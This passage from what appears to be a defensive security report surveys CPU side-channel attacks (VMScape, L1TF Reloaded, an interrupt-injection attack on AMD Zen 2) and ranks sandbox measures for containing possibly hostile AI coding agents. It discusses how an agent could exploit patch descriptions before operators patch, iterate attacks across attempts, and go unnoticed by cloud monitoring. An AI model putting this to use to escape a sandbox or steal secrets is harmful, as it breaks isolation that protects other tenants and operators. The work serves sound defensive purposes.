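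Ge, Yarom and colleagues took partitioning further in *Time Protection* (2019), using seL4, a small kernel with much of its behaviour mathematically proved correct. Their version uses page colouring for shared caches and gives each tenant its own copy of the kernel. When a core switches between tenants, the kernel clears the core's private state and waits until a fixed time has passed, so that the length of the switch reveals nothing. This closed or greatly reduced the channels they tested. Some leakage remained on Intel hardware because software could not clear every internal structure. Tenants running at the same time can still slow each other down by competing for the connection to main memory.

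seL4's combination of protections is a useful list of requirements for an agent sandbox, but seL4 itself is less useful because coding agents need Linux and its tools. Ordinary Linux does not provide this combination.

### Shared memory pages

Some hosts merge identical memory pages from different virtual machines, a feature Linux calls kernel samepage merging (KSM). Turning it off stops an attacker from using Flush+Reload on those pages, but the host then uses more memory. AWS reports that its virtual machines never share memory pages. Firecracker's documentation covers KSM in its advice on side channels.

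Containers can still share cached files when KSM is off. MicroVMs cloned from one snapshot can also share memory, if the host keeps a single copy of every page that the clones have not changed. Sandbox companies like snapshots because they make start-up fast. Using a separate snapshot for each customer would limit the sharing to that customer's sandboxes. None of these changes affects Prime+Probe, Spectre or contention attacks, because they don't need shared pages.

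### Performance counters and other diagnostic tools

Blocking access to the processor's event counters denies an agent a direct view of what the hardware is doing. It also prevents some legitimate performance work, though most coding tasks don't need the counters.

Restricting access to performance counters mainly makes attacks harder to develop. uGen succeeded far less often without its hardware tools, but those tools did more than read the counters, so the experiment doesn't show how much the counters contributed. A finished attack needs only timing measurements, and an agent with a compiler and a precise clock can write some of the missing tools itself.

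Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested whether sandboxed programs could call the Linux function that opens the counters, because attackers have used bugs in that function to take over the kernel. Blocking it therefore helps protect against kernel attacks as well as side channels. Operators can also hide frequency readings, which would remove the simplest version of the frequency attack.

### Updated systems that still leaked

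Updates fix known flaws, usually with a modest loss of speed, but several recent attacks worked on fully updated systems.

| Attack | Affected processors | Where the attacker starts | Measured leak | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1TF Reloaded (2025) | Intel, up to Coffee Lake | A virtual machine | About 1 byte per second | Patch to Linux's hypervisor, memory isolation |
| VMScape (2025) | AMD Zen 1 to 5, Intel Coffee Lake | A virtual machine | 32 bytes per second on Zen 4 | Linux clears branch predictions at an extra point |
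| Interrupt injection (2026) | AMD lists Zen 1 to 4, wrong predictions also seen on Intel | A program without special permissions | 5.47 bytes per second on Zen 2 | Linux patch for AMD |

VMScape is an attack developed by researchers at ETH Zurich. According to their security mailing list summary (Openwall, 2025), the branch predictor on every AMD Zen processor did not fully distinguish between a virtual machine and its host. A hostile virtual machine could therefore influence predictions in QEMU, a host program that provides virtual disks and other devices. SecurityWeek reports that the attack found and read a disk-encryption key in 1,092 seconds (about 18 minutes).

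The Linux fix clears the predictor after a virtual machine stops running and before the host program resumes. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* puts the typical slowdown at about 1%. According to Kaspersky's *Virtual-machine escape*, AMD's memory encryption for virtual machines gives further protection, and a real attack on modern servers is unlikely. Intel's *VMSCAPE* (2025) states that existing defences can stop the attack on Intel processors. The demonstration used QEMU, but Firecracker also runs as an ordinary program on the host, so a similar attack on an unpatched Firecracker host seems possible in principle.

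The MIT attack of August 2026, described in Trujillo and Yan's *TONTOU*, exploits the delay between clearing the predictor and using it. A timer interrupts the kernel during that delay, and the kernel's own interrupt code corrupts the predictor again. On an AMD Zen 2 machine with the standard defences on, the attack read kernel memory with 91.97% accuracy and found the file of hashed passwords in five of ten attempts.

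The results on other processors are weaker. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the technique caused wrong predictions in the kernel in 0.75% of tries on Zen 2, 0.22% on Intel's Arrow Lake, 0.037% on Intel's older Cascade Lake Refresh, and none on Zen 4. This kind of attack requires both a wrong prediction and suitable code in the kernel. Trujillo and Yan did not steal data on Intel, though they believe it is possible. Intel responded in *TONTOU* (2026) that it has seen no complete attack on its processors and plans no new guidance.

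On Zen 2, the researchers also used the core's second thread to slow the kernel down at the vulnerable point. Disabling SMT would prevent this slowdown, but nobody appears to have tested whether the attack would still work without it.

The fix was slow to reach users and easy to miss. Trujillo and Yan told AMD about the problem on 5 February, and the Linux fix is dated 2 June. AMD's *Safe RET Interrupt Vulnerability* (2026) followed on 6 August. As The Hacker News points out, that bulletin named neither the Linux patch nor a kernel version, and the flaw had no CVE number, the standard identifier for a vulnerability. Tools that search for missing patches by CVE number would not have found it. The description attached to the Linux fix had publicly explained the problem two months before AMD's bulletin. An agent that reads such descriptions as they appear could start work on an attack before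 many operators know they need the patch.

Updates also don't change the underlying design. VUSec's *Training Solo* describes another attack that uses the kernel's own code to mistrain the predictor, so it works even when all known defences for isolating the predictor are switched on. Operators should install updates promptly but expect more flaws of this kind.

### Limits on running time and attempts

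A time limit on the sandbox can interrupt a slow leak. A ten-minute limit would have stopped VMScape, which took 18 minutes, and the MIT attack, which took about as long to find the password file. L1TF Reloaded needed several hours even after it had found its starting point. But the Cloud Run attack took 19 seconds on average once the attacker had reached the right machine, and VUSec's attack on Linux took three to five minutes.

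An attacker may also be able to use a new sandbox to continue an attack it began in the last one. Much of what an attacker learns about a host, such as where the kernel sits in memory, stays valid until the host restarts. A time limit on each sandbox works better if the operator also deletes the sandbox's files and starts the next sandbox on a different machine.

Limiting the number of attempts matters more for agents than for finished attack programs, because an agent can correct its program after each failure. The MIT attack found the password file half the time. At that rate, four independent attempts have a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, and an agent that makes corrections between attempts may do better. In ProcReverser, agents ran about 23 programs for each question about a processor. A limit of five would have forced them to choose experiments much more carefully.

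Such a limit is hard to apply to ordinary coding, where an agent may compile and test a program hundreds of times a day. To an outside observer, a failed side-channel experiment can look like any other short program. Monitoring is not a reliable substitute. Google and AWS knew that Hertogh and colleagues were testing attacks on their clouds, but their monitoring systems detected none of the work over several months.

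Neither kind of limit helps much if someone develops the attack elsewhere and uses the sandbox only to run it.

### Ranking the measures

The ranking assumes the operator installs updates promptly and wants to protect other people's secrets from an agent that may be hostile. Keeping secrets off the machine comes first because it works even against unknown hardware flaws. A dedicated machine is not enough if the operator also stores passwords or runs another customer's agents on it.

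Separate cores and caches come second because they remove the shared hardware that most attacks need, whatever language the agent uses. A ban on native code ranks below them because attacks written in JavaScript have worked. Time limits rank above coarse clocks because attackers have found many substitutes for a clock. Limits on diagnostic tools come last because they hinder developing an attack far more than running one.

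Nobody has tested all these measures against the same attacker, so their order is based on reasoning. The last column gives the evidence for each measure individually.

| Rank | Measure | What it removes | What remains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No machine shared with secrets | Local attacks through shared hardware | Timing over a network, secrets given to the agent | Reasoning, because there is nothing nearby to steal |
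| 2 | No shared core or last-level cache | Contention inside a core, attacks on private caches, Prime+Probe | Attacks on the host's kernel or hypervisor, competition for main memory | Measurement for single channels, reasoning for the combination |
| 3 | No native code | Direct control of the cache and access to the cycle counter | Slower attacks from JavaScript or WebAssembly | Measurement of attack speed, no test with agents |
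| 4 | Short running times and few attempts | Slow leaks, much of the trial and error | Fast attacks, attacks developed elsewhere | Measured attack times, reasoning about agents |
| 5 | Coarse clocks | Many attacks on secrets that appear only once | Repeated measurements, substitute timers | Measurement of attacks, reasoning about agents |
| 6 | Fewer diagnostic tools | Help with calibration and finding mistakes | Finished attacks, tools the agent writes itself | One small experiment with agents (uGen), which removed several tools together |
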